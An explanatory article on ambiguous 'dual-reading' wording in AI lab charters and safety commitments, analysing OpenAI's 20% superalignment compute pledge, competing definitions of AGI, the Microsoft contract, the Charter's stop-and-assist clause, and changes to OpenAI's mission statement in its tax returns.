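# Dual-reading language in AI lab charters and safety commitments

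## What dual-reading language is and where it appears

Dual-reading language is wording that supports both a broad reading, the ambitious meaning an ordinary member of the public would take from it, and a narrow reading, the more modest meaning the speaker can fall back on when asked for proof. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, often use it. They describe their products as "safe", their purpose as "beneficial", their goal as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, loosely a system as capable as a person) and their models as "aligned" with human wishes. Critics charge that the companies gain public trust from the broad reading but take responsibility only for the narrow one. Defenders reply that nobody can write exact rules for a technology that changes every few months.

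Outsiders can rarely inspect a lab's models or budgets, so they have to rely on what the lab writes. In July 2024, five US senators sent OpenAI a letter questioning its safety practices. The letter, which Senator Schatz's office (2024) released, said the public must be able to trust the company's "fidelity to its public promises and mission," among other things.

### The documents

A charter states a lab's mission and the principles the lab says it will follow. The company's leaders write it for recruits, donors, investors and officials, and it usually has little legal force. OpenAI is a partial exception, because a non-profit foundation with a charitable mission controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general that set conditions for its restructuring. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* argues that this agreement and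 the law oblige OpenAI to put the mission ahead of profit, and that a year of its conduct shows it has not done so. If so, the meaning of a few words in a mission statement is partly a legal question.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google its Frontier Safety Framework and xAI its Risk Management Framework. The companies write these texts themselves, mainly for governments and safety researchers. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US labs promised world leaders that they would keep such frameworks and follow them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits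 of their own safety commitments* that legislators left both the content and the checking to the companies. Some labs also publish a compliance framework, a separate text written to meet a legal duty.

Labs publish a system card, a safety report that some call a model card, with each major model. Researchers, business customers and journalists read it. It mostly records which tests the lab ran and the results, so it is where the lab applies its general promises to a particular model. Disputes over wording often surface there, as when OpenAI defended its release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 by calling a passage of its own framework ambiguous.

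The loosest type of document is the public pledge, which covers any other promise a lab makes publicly. It may be a blog post, a reply to a legislator, a list of voluntary commitments agreed with the White House, or a social media post by the chief executive. Pledges have no fixed form and usually no version history, and little holds a company to them except its reputation and general law on misleading statements.

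### Where the idea comes from

The nearest ancestor of dual-reading language is the motte-and-bailey doctrine, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel described in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) and named after a type of medieval castle. People wanted to live in the bailey, the pleasant land inside a ditch, but could hold it only against light attack. Under heavy attack they withdrew to the motte, a dark, dank stone tower on a mound that was very hard to capture, and returned to the bailey when the attackers gave up. In the doctrine, the bailey is an exciting claim that its proponents want but cannot defend, and the motte is a dull claim that they can. Shackel accused postmodernist writers of "systematic vacillation" because they withdrew to the dull claims when a critic pressed them and returned to the exciting ones once the critic had gone.

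A small version of this manoeuvre can fit into a single phrase, which Shackel calls a Troll's Truism. This is a mildly ambiguous statement whose trivially true reading lends credibility to an exciting but false one. One of his examples is the book title *The Social Construction of Reality*. The title is startling if "reality" means the world, but the book soon explains that it means people's beliefs about the world, which is a much milder claim. Shackel also describes arbitrary redefinition, or "Humpty Dumptying", after the Lewis Carroll character who makes a word mean whatever he chooses. A company can do the same by giving a public slogan a private definition.

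Scott Alexander's blog post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped spread the term well beyond philosophy. The term needs some adjustment to fit a company. Shackel wrote about doctrines, which are true or false, whereas a charter or pledge consists largely of promises, which the lab keeps or breaks. A lab that retreats to its motte therefore reduces its obligations. A company also speaks through many people. An executive may give the broad reading on a stage and a lawyer the narrow one in a letter, without either contradicting themselves. Shackel has since addressed this complication by arguing that a doctrine is a body of claims, not a single argument, so critics can fairly hold its adherents to account even when different people defend different parts of it.

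Shackel also held that the diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. The blog post *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016) quotes this as one of his stronger claims and argues that unclear points in his account complicate them. The claim is too strong, at least for promises, because a company found to have made a promise with two readings can repair the damage by publicly choosing one.

Researchers who study organisations have viewed similar behaviour more sympathetically. In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clear communication is not always effective. People in organisations pursue several goals at once, often conflicting ones, and ambiguous wording can serve them better than precision. He argued that this "strategic ambiguity" makes change easier and promotes "unified diversity", in which people with different views support the same words. A mission to build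 AI for everyone's benefit has this effect when it lets a researcher who fears catastrophe and an investor who hopes for returns support the same company. Strategic ambiguity also preserves privileged positions, Eisenberg argued, and amplifies whatever readers already think of the speaker, so a trusted lab gets the benefit of the doubt.

*They are always ambiguous when they don't know* (2023) lists two advantages of ambiguous statements, that they facilitate change and that they are easier to deny. Eisenberg had earlier defended the first, and Shackel had attacked something close to the second. The same sentence can offer both advantages.

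### Neighbouring cases

A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary. Google, for example, uses the word "meaningful" in its framework to decide when a model's new capabilities require it to test again, but nobody can say exactly when new capabilities become meaningful. Two readers can agree completely on what a vague word means and still disagree about a borderline model. Vague wording becomes dual-reading language when the speaker invites the public to picture the clear cases and then, when questioned, draws the line where few people would have put it.

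Plain ambiguity is usually an accident. A phrase happens to have two meanings, and the writer clears it up as soon as somebody asks.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as democracy and art, are "essentially contested", meaning that people who use them sincerely and competently will keep disagreeing about their proper meaning. "Beneficial" is probably one of these concepts, and "safe" may be one in part. In Gallie's cases, however, each party argues for one meaning, whereas the complaint about dual-reading language is that a single speaker uses both.

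Openly dropping a commitment is different from using dual-reading language. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy without the earlier promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. People may condemn that decision, but anyone who compares the versions can see it. A lab can also break a promise that has only one reading, such as a deadline. xAI set itself a date for publishing a full safety framework and, by Gallagher's account, missed it by six months.

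### Four tests

The charge that a lab has used dual-reading language comes to four claims, and a critic needs all of them.

1. Two readings exist, and they require different things of the lab.
2. The lab led its audience to the broad reading.
3. The lab relied on the narrow reading when someone challenged it.
4. Clearer wording was available at low cost.

The obvious objection to the first test is that a sufficiently hostile reader can find a second meaning in almost any sentence. One can guard against this by looking for a possible scenario in which the lab keeps its word on one reading and breaks it on the other. If no such scenario exists, the dispute is about tone. The broad reading must also be one that reasonable people actually hold, since defenders of a text often complain, sometimes correctly, that critics are attacking a claim nobody made.

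On the second test, a lab can fairly object that it doesn't write the headlines and that journalists drop qualifications. The best evidence is therefore what the lab put in its opening sentence, where it put the qualification, and whether it corrected people who missed it. How specialists read the words also matters, since they are the least likely to misread them. A lab may also answer that no sensible person takes such statements literally, which is close to the legal idea of puffery. But the ordinary reader's interpretation has some support too. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their widely shared "ordinary meaning", which may not match what experts understand by them.

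The third test may wrongly count against a lab that gives the narrow reading under questioning because it meant that all along. If the lab stated the narrow reading at the outset, with similar prominence, there is little reason for suspicion. Suspicion is reasonable if that reading first appears after critics have shown that the lab fell short of the broad one. Often nobody has challenged the lab, and then critics can say only that the wording leaves room for a retreat to the narrow reading.

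The fourth test addresses the strongest objection, that vague wording can be honest. A lab writing a policy for models it has not yet built does not know what those models will do, which tests will still be informative or what safeguards will exist. Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023) survey research on ambiguity in organisations and distinguish an intrinsic perspective, which treats ambiguity as an inherent part of organisational decisions, from a strategic one, which treats it as something people construct through language. Much of the vagueness in safety frameworks could well be intrinsic.

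Setting precise terms too early can also do harm. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Hardware improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. Early in a technology's life, regulators understand too little to choose good terms, and a badly chosen term can work against the rule's purpose. Labs drafting their own rules face the same difficulty.

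This objection is sound, but it applies to some sentences more than others. A lab cannot know what its models will be able to do in three years, but it knows what it has decided to spend or publish, and uncertainty about the world is no reason to be vague about those decisions. Where the future is unknown, a writer can state which part is unsettled, who will settle it and by when, and what applies until then. Applying the test fairly means considering only wording the lab could have chosen with what it knew at the time, and allowing for real drawbacks to the lab, such as giving away commercial secrets or taking on legal liability.

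None of the four tests requires an intent to deceive. Outsiders almost never see the drafts or discussions behind a lab's announcement. Several people write it, and different people with different interests may interpret it a year later. A reader who relied on the broad reading is equally misled whether or not anyone intended it, and the remedy is the same. A lab can meet all four tests through haste, optimism or a change of management, so meeting them does not by itself show that the lab was dishonest.

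### The 20% compute pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team's task was to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In the first paragraph of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute means processing power, in practice mostly access to specialised chips. Further down, OpenAI described the pledge a little differently, saying it would dedicate the 20% "over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. The new team was its "chief basic research bet", but OpenAI expected many teams to contribute.

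These sentences don't specify which compute the 20% is a share of, who receives it, or when. On the broadest reading, OpenAI would give the Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power every year. On a narrow reading, it would use an amount equal to a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 on alignment work anywhere in the company, at some point before July 2027. The team itself did not know which reading was right. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said nobody ever explained whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with the bulk in the final year.

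An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer matters. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year, and its total supply then doubled annually, giving 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the four years.

| Reading | Compute due over four years | Earliest point at which OpenAI could have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all OpenAI's compute, every year | 300 units | July 2024 |
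| A fifth of the July 2023 amount, every year | 80 units | July 2024 |
| A fifth of the July 2023 amount, in four equal parts | 20 units | July 2024 |
| A fifth of the July 2023 amount, at any time in the four years | 20 units | July 2027 |

In this example, the last reading requires little more than 1% of the company's compute over the period, and the first requires fifteen times as much. The pledge plainly satisfies the first test.

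The evidence on the second test is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety's specialist newsletter, *AISN #14*, described the new team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post described the mission in its headline as eating up a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, welcomed the pledge in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* as a real and meaningful commitment. But OpenAI wrote "to date" both times it gave the figure, so readers who imagined a fifth of all future compute missed a stated qualification. They had better reason to think the compute was for the team, since OpenAI introduced the two together in its opening paragraph. Leike spoke with some care on this point. In the 2023 AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he said the compute would go "to this effort", then rephrased that as the effort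 of alignment.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Most of these sources said the compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and staff pressure brought him back. One said the shortage had existed from the start. All of them spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Leike said publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". The accounts count against OpenAI if the commitment is read as giving the team its 20% at once. Because none includes a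 figure for what the team received, they leave open whether OpenAI was keeping pace with 5% a year.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn's article from that month rules out the end of 2024, which The Mendocino Voice (2026) gives as the date of the news in its report of a former employee's trial testimony. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024.

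The challenge relevant to the third test came from the five senators, who asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it would dedicate. They left out the words "to date" and so assumed a larger base than OpenAI had promised. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which made the question easier to answer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was upholding the commitment. In his letter he kept the limit to resources that OpenAI "had secured" and said the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman then posted, as NDTV (2024) reported, that OpenAI had committed the previous July to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

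This differs somewhat from OpenAI's announcement the previous July, which named superintelligence alignment as the purpose of the compute and described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. The announcement supports the claim that several teams could share the 20%, but gives much less support to the claim that every kind of safety work counts. OpenAI had retreated further than even the narrow reading of its own words allowed. At the same time, Altman left out "to date", which made the public version of the pledge sound larger while its purpose was becoming looser.

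OpenAI could easily have worded the commitment more clearly. It knew how much compute it had secured by July 2023, and it already divided compute among its teams every quarter. It could have promised Superalignment at least 5% of the secured compute in each of the four years, or said that all alignment teams would share the 20%, with no minimum in any one year. Neither wording would have revealed how much compute OpenAI owned. Honest uncertainty partly excuses the vague schedule, because nobody could predict when the large experiments would be ready to run, but it does little to excuse the vagueness about who would receive the compute.

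The case also shows why intent is a poor guide. OpenAI's announcement lists Leike and Sutskever as its authors, and their team stood to gain most from a strict reading, so they are unlikely to have left the wording loose to deprive their own team of chips. The loose wording became useful to the company later, after they had left and other people had to explain what the pledge meant.

Under the narrowest reading of the pledge, OpenAI cannot break it before July 2027. Even then, outsiders will be unable to check it unless the company publishes what it counts towards the 20%. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring models is different from research into aligning superintelligence, so it would be hard to count towards the pledge as worded in July 2023, but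 OpenAI could reasonably include it under Altman's wording of August 2024.

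## The meanings of "AGI" in charters and contracts

"AGI" has several definitions, some of them fairly precise, and a system can meet one while failing another. The choice of definition matters because OpenAI has attached consequences to the term. Until April 2026, an official finding that OpenAI had built AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. In its Charter, OpenAI also promises to help a rival that comes close to AGI first.

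### Five definitions

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition means checking whether AI systems outperform people at more than half of the work people are paid to do. OpenAI did not specify how to measure that half (by tasks, jobs or wages), whether physical work counts, or whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones. These choices can determine whether AI systems qualify as AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that desk work makes up 60% of all paid work, and that AI systems outperform people at 80% of desk work but at no physical work. They would then outperform people at 48% of all paid work, so they would qualify only if physical work were excluded. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gives the definition as "all" economically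 valuable work instead of "most", which is a much higher bar.

OpenAI's later definition is shorter. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, a phrase from a 2023 essay by Sam Altman. The definition doesn't mention work or autonomy, so a system that reasons better than most people but cannot do a job reliably might meet it. OpenAI gave no test for deciding whether a system qualifies.

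A third definition comes from OpenAI's unpublished contract with Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 press report on the companies' 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability" to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Because the condition was an ability to earn the money, someone would have had to judge a forecast of profits, even though the dollar figure makes this seem the easiest definition to check.

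In a 2023 paper, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale for AGI rather than a single threshold. Their "Levels of AGI" rate a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it covers, and count only non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person across that range, or slightly better. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, and the higher levels require, in turn, the 90th percentile, the 99th, and better performance than any human. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the paper as saying that no system of its day had reached any level of genuine AGI, although the paper listed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI".

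*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It describes AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human abilities, to divide intelligence into ten areas worth 10% each, including reasoning, vision, speed and long-term memory. Evaluators give the system tasks adapted from human intelligence tests, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and that 100% describes somebody who has mastered every area, a standard most graduates would not meet.

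### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first GPT-6 model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Astra scored 66% with the benchmark's standard set of tools and 99.9% with a more elaborate one, according to Forlini. OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8%.

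| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Not shown | How much paid work it does better than people, and whether physical work counts |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | Yes, in Brockman's personal view | What the reader means by "smarter" |
| $100 billion in profits | Not shown | Whose forecast of profits one accepts |
| Levels of AGI | Above "Emerging"; "Competent" is plausible | Results across ordinary skilled tasks, including learning new ones |
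| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not shown | Memory, vision and speed more than reasoning |

The most relevant evidence for the Charter's definition would compare models with people at their jobs. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that the company left GDPval out of Astra's launch materials. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) concluded that the public evidence did not yet show that Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, and called it "proto-AGI".

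The result is less obvious under the scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and 7 out of 10 in reasoning, where they place the ARC-AGI tests, so Astra's two most striking results could add at most three points to GPT-5's 57%. Most of the other missing points are in memory, vision and speed. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a model that still scored zero there could reach 90% at best. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a model would have a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, objects that this type of definition leaves open whether a system only has to perform well when prompted or must also act on its own initiative.

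So Brockman's view was defensible on the loosest of the five definitions and unproven on the strictest. He was fairly open about this, telling reporters that readers could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that he did not declare AGI on the company's behalf and described AGI as more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He made this qualification in the same briefing as the slogan, so it is hard to call it a retreat under pressure.

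Altman has been less consistent. In a Forbes profile, quoted in Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He gave the exciting version first and the modest one afterwards, which fits the third of the four tests, though it is unclear whether anyone had challenged him in between. According to Windows Central, Altman also said of AGI on a podcast that "we never defined that", although the Charter had contained a definition since 2018. But he had already called AGI "not a super-useful term" in an interview that Fortune (2025) cites, so he has at least made his doubts public.

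### The Microsoft agreement

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power and planned to earn some of it by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The deal excluded AGI. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached it, and Microsoft would have no commercial rights to the resulting system. This was meant to stop one investor from owning a technology that OpenAI had promised to humanity. It also gave the two companies opposite interests in how AGI was defined, because OpenAI could free itself from a licence by declaring AGI early, which would hurt Microsoft.

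The Charter's definition was too loose for this purpose, and Willison observes that a contract that depends on AGI needs something more concrete. The companies addressed this in 2023 with the $100 billion test. It protected the investors, because OpenAI could not declare AGI until its systems were capable of generating enough money to pay them in full. But the test had little to do with general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions in economic value. Conversely, a system that outperformed people at most work might earn little if competitors sold something similar cheaply.

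Companies often define a term for a single contract, and this need not mislead anyone. But OpenAI was telling the public that AGI was excluded from its commercial licences, and the only definition most readers could find was the Charter's. Those readers had good reason to think that Microsoft's rights would end once machines outperformed people at most paid work. Under the reported contract, those rights could have continued well past that point.

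In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and exclusive hosting of its API on Azure, until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft would also end when the panel verified AGI. The panel prevented OpenAI from escaping the contract simply by announcing AGI, but it helped outsiders less, because the companies did not publish the definition the experts would apply. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

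Two months later they replaced these terms. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April:

- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
- Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI.
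- OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider, although Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner and usually gets new products first.

The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. Brockman confirmed to reporters in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger for OpenAI. The contract is still private, but nothing public suggests that any of Microsoft's rights now depend on AGI.

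The companies solved their problem by replacing the word "AGI" with dates, such as the end of 2030, which are easy to verify. The change also let OpenAI's leaders talk about AGI with less risk. If Brockman had formally declared a year earlier that OpenAI had reached it, large sums of money would have been at stake and, from October 2025, a panel of experts would have had to review the declaration.

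### The promise to stop competing

The other consequence is in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves too little time for safety, so it commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

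Few companies have promised anything so generous to a competitor. Almost every term in the trigger is open, however:

- "Value-aligned": OpenAI does not state whose values the project must share, or how closely.
- "Safety-conscious": this could mean safer than OpenAI, as safe as OpenAI, or merely concerned about safety.
- "Project": a rival company might count, or only a non-profit or government effort.
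- "Comes close": the two-year figure is the only guide to how close.
- "AGI": the Charter's definition applies, with all the gaps described above.
- "Before we do": if both are close, it is unclear how far ahead the other project must be.
- "Better-than-even chance": OpenAI names nobody to make the estimate, and forecasters disagree widely.
- "Success": this could mean building AGI at all, or building it safely.
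- "Typical" and "might": even the one numerical condition is only an example.

The duty is also vague, because "stop competing" could mean ending the training of new models or withdrawing products from sale, and "assisting" could mean anything from giving advice to handing over computing power. Suppose OpenAI's forecasters gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI a smaller one. A member of the public would expect OpenAI to stop competing and help Anthropic. OpenAI could answer that it did not consider Anthropic value-aligned, or that this was not a typical case, and keep competing without violating the Charter's wording. The clause therefore passes the first test for dual-reading language.

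Some of this vagueness reflected real uncertainty. In 2018 OpenAI could not know who its rivals would be or what warning signs would precede AGI, and a rigid trigger might have obliged it to assist the wrong project. But it could, with little effort, have named who would make the decision or promised to publish a yearly judgement on whether any project qualified. On the third test, critics can say only that the clause leaves room for a narrow reading, because OpenAI has not publicly relied on one.

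It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-minded rival, because the company's new statement of principles omits the promise. But that omission does not withdraw the promise from the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026 with the clause intact. On the other hand, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its June policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work. The company does not appear to have said publicly whether the clause still binds it.

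Brockman's remarks about Astra make it even less clear whether the promise still applies. If OpenAI has already built AGI, nobody else can build it "before we do", so the promise has expired unused. It could still apply if the standard is the Charter's own definition and nobody has met it. OpenAI's leaders can therefore weaken a safety commitment by speaking enthusiastically about a product, which is a good reason to want a formal answer on whether the commitment still holds.

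### Whether a loose goal is still useful

Some researchers would prefer to drop AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term creates an "illusion of consensus". Because everyone uses the same word, people assume they agree on what the field is trying to build and don't debate what it should build. The paper cites the $100 billion test as a stark departure from OpenAI's public definition. It also describes "conceptual arbitrage", in which developers pursue their own understanding of a goal while outsiders believe a system has achieved something it has not. Its main remedy is to replace the one general goal with many specific ones.

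They object that talk of AGI hides disagreement about what the word means, not that the word is contested. Privacy and fairness are contested too, and scholars have argued that disagreement over privacy is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. They concede that better definitions, such as the Google DeepMind levels, go some way towards fixing the problem, but they doubt that any definition can overcome the hype the word now carries. They also think that a single unifying goal conflicts with the variety they want.

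Another reply is that a loosely defined goal can still guide research. Medical researchers don't agree on what would count as a complete cure for cancer, but the phrase "curing cancer" still helps them recruit colleagues and choose problems. Eisenberg's "unified diversity" describes the same benefit. "AGI" has worked this way for OpenAI, which built a research programme around it while its leaders gave varying accounts of what it meant. On this view, the vagueness is harmless because researchers learn what they are looking for as they go.

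The reply is convincing for research but much weaker for promises. Researchers can make progress toward AGI without defining it exactly, but a duty that begins when someone reaches AGI is useless unless people can tell when that has happened. Microsoft and OpenAI evidently came to the same conclusion about their contract. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposed limits on the capability of future systems and suggested measuring it by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but the stop-and-assist clause still depends on the term "AGI".

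Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. Few would object to that goal, but people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence.

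## What "benefits all of humanity" commits a lab to

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which sounds like a promise to every person alive. Neither OpenAI's Charter nor the agreements with two states that let the company restructure in October 2025 include a test for whether it has kept that promise.

### Five meanings

Readers could take the mission in at least five ways, and different evidence would show failure in each case.

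- Everyone gains: each person ends up better off than they would have been without AGI. It fails if any sizeable group ends up worse off, such as workers who lose their jobs and find nothing as good.
- Gains exceed harms: AGI does more good than harm in total, even if many people lose. Only an overall estimate of good and harm could show failure, and people would dispute any such estimate.
- Everyone has access: anyone who wants to use AGI can do so. It fails if prices, export rules or missing languages shut out a country or an income group.
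- Profits are shared: people outside the company receive a substantial part of the money. It fails if investors and staff keep nearly all of it.
- Nobody is exploited: no group bears the costs of AGI for other people's benefit without consent or fair pay. Underpaid data labellers would be evidence of failure, as would writers whose work a lab took without permission.

Suppose AGI raises the incomes of seven billion people by $1,000 a year each and lowers those of another billion by $3,000 each. The gains total $7 trillion a year and the losses $3 trillion, for a net gain of $4 trillion. The mission has succeeded if "benefits all of humanity" refers only to the total, but it has failed if the phrase requires everyone to gain. All eight billion people, including the billion AGI made poorer, might also have access to it.

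OpenAI uses several of these meanings. In a letter to California's attorney general defending its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) wrote of ensuring that "the technology benefits everyone". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, describes a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", but also says that AI will be "hugely beneficial on the whole", which could be true even if some people end up worse off. He does not mention exploitation, but he wants to give everyone access and to see prosperity "widely shared". He leaves much of the sharing to governments, which he says "may need to consider new economic models".

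OpenAI gives access a prominent place when it reports what it has done for the public. In its tax return for 2023, it mentions free use of advanced models through ChatGPT, and in the one for 2024, free use of a smaller model, o1-mini. Free access is a real benefit and easy to check. But a person can use a free chatbot and still lose their job to it, so free access is much less than OpenAI's mission seems to promise.

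Failure is also harder to show because OpenAI doesn't specify what to compare the outcome with. A world with OpenAI's AGI might be worse than a world without AGI, but better than one where a careless rival built it first. And because the mission is about AGI, OpenAI could argue that nobody can judge whether it has failed until AGI exists, whatever harm ChatGPT does in the meantime.

### The mission in OpenAI's tax returns

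Tax-exempt organisations in the US file a yearly return, Form 990, which asks for a brief description of their mission. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the tax authority can use the answer to judge whether an organisation should keep its exemption. He extracted OpenAI's answers for each year from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | OpenAI's description of its mission |
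|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any pressure to make money; help the world build safe AI; spread the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible; share plans openly |
| 2018 and 2019 | Drops the sentence about sharing plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Build "general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity", without "most likely to"; OpenAI will itself develop and deploy safe AI, where it had earlier wanted to help the world build it |
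| 2022 and 2023 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | "To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and nothing else |

The filing data reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* for 2018 and Intellispect's *Openai Inc* for 2021 match this history. Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but it was in only two. The phrase "safe AI technology" does appear in every return before the one for 2024.

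The last change was by far the largest. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring. The mission in that return omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

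Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the deletions while reviewing the return. He argued in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that the deletions "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now gives profits a higher priority than the safety of its products. He also argued, more practically, that it will be hard to hold either board responsible for safety if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it.

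The main reply is that OpenAI had already used the sentence in its 2018 Charter, so for years it described its mission one way to the public and another way to the tax authority. The sentence was also in OpenAI's articles of incorporation before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes those articles to argue against the restructuring. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

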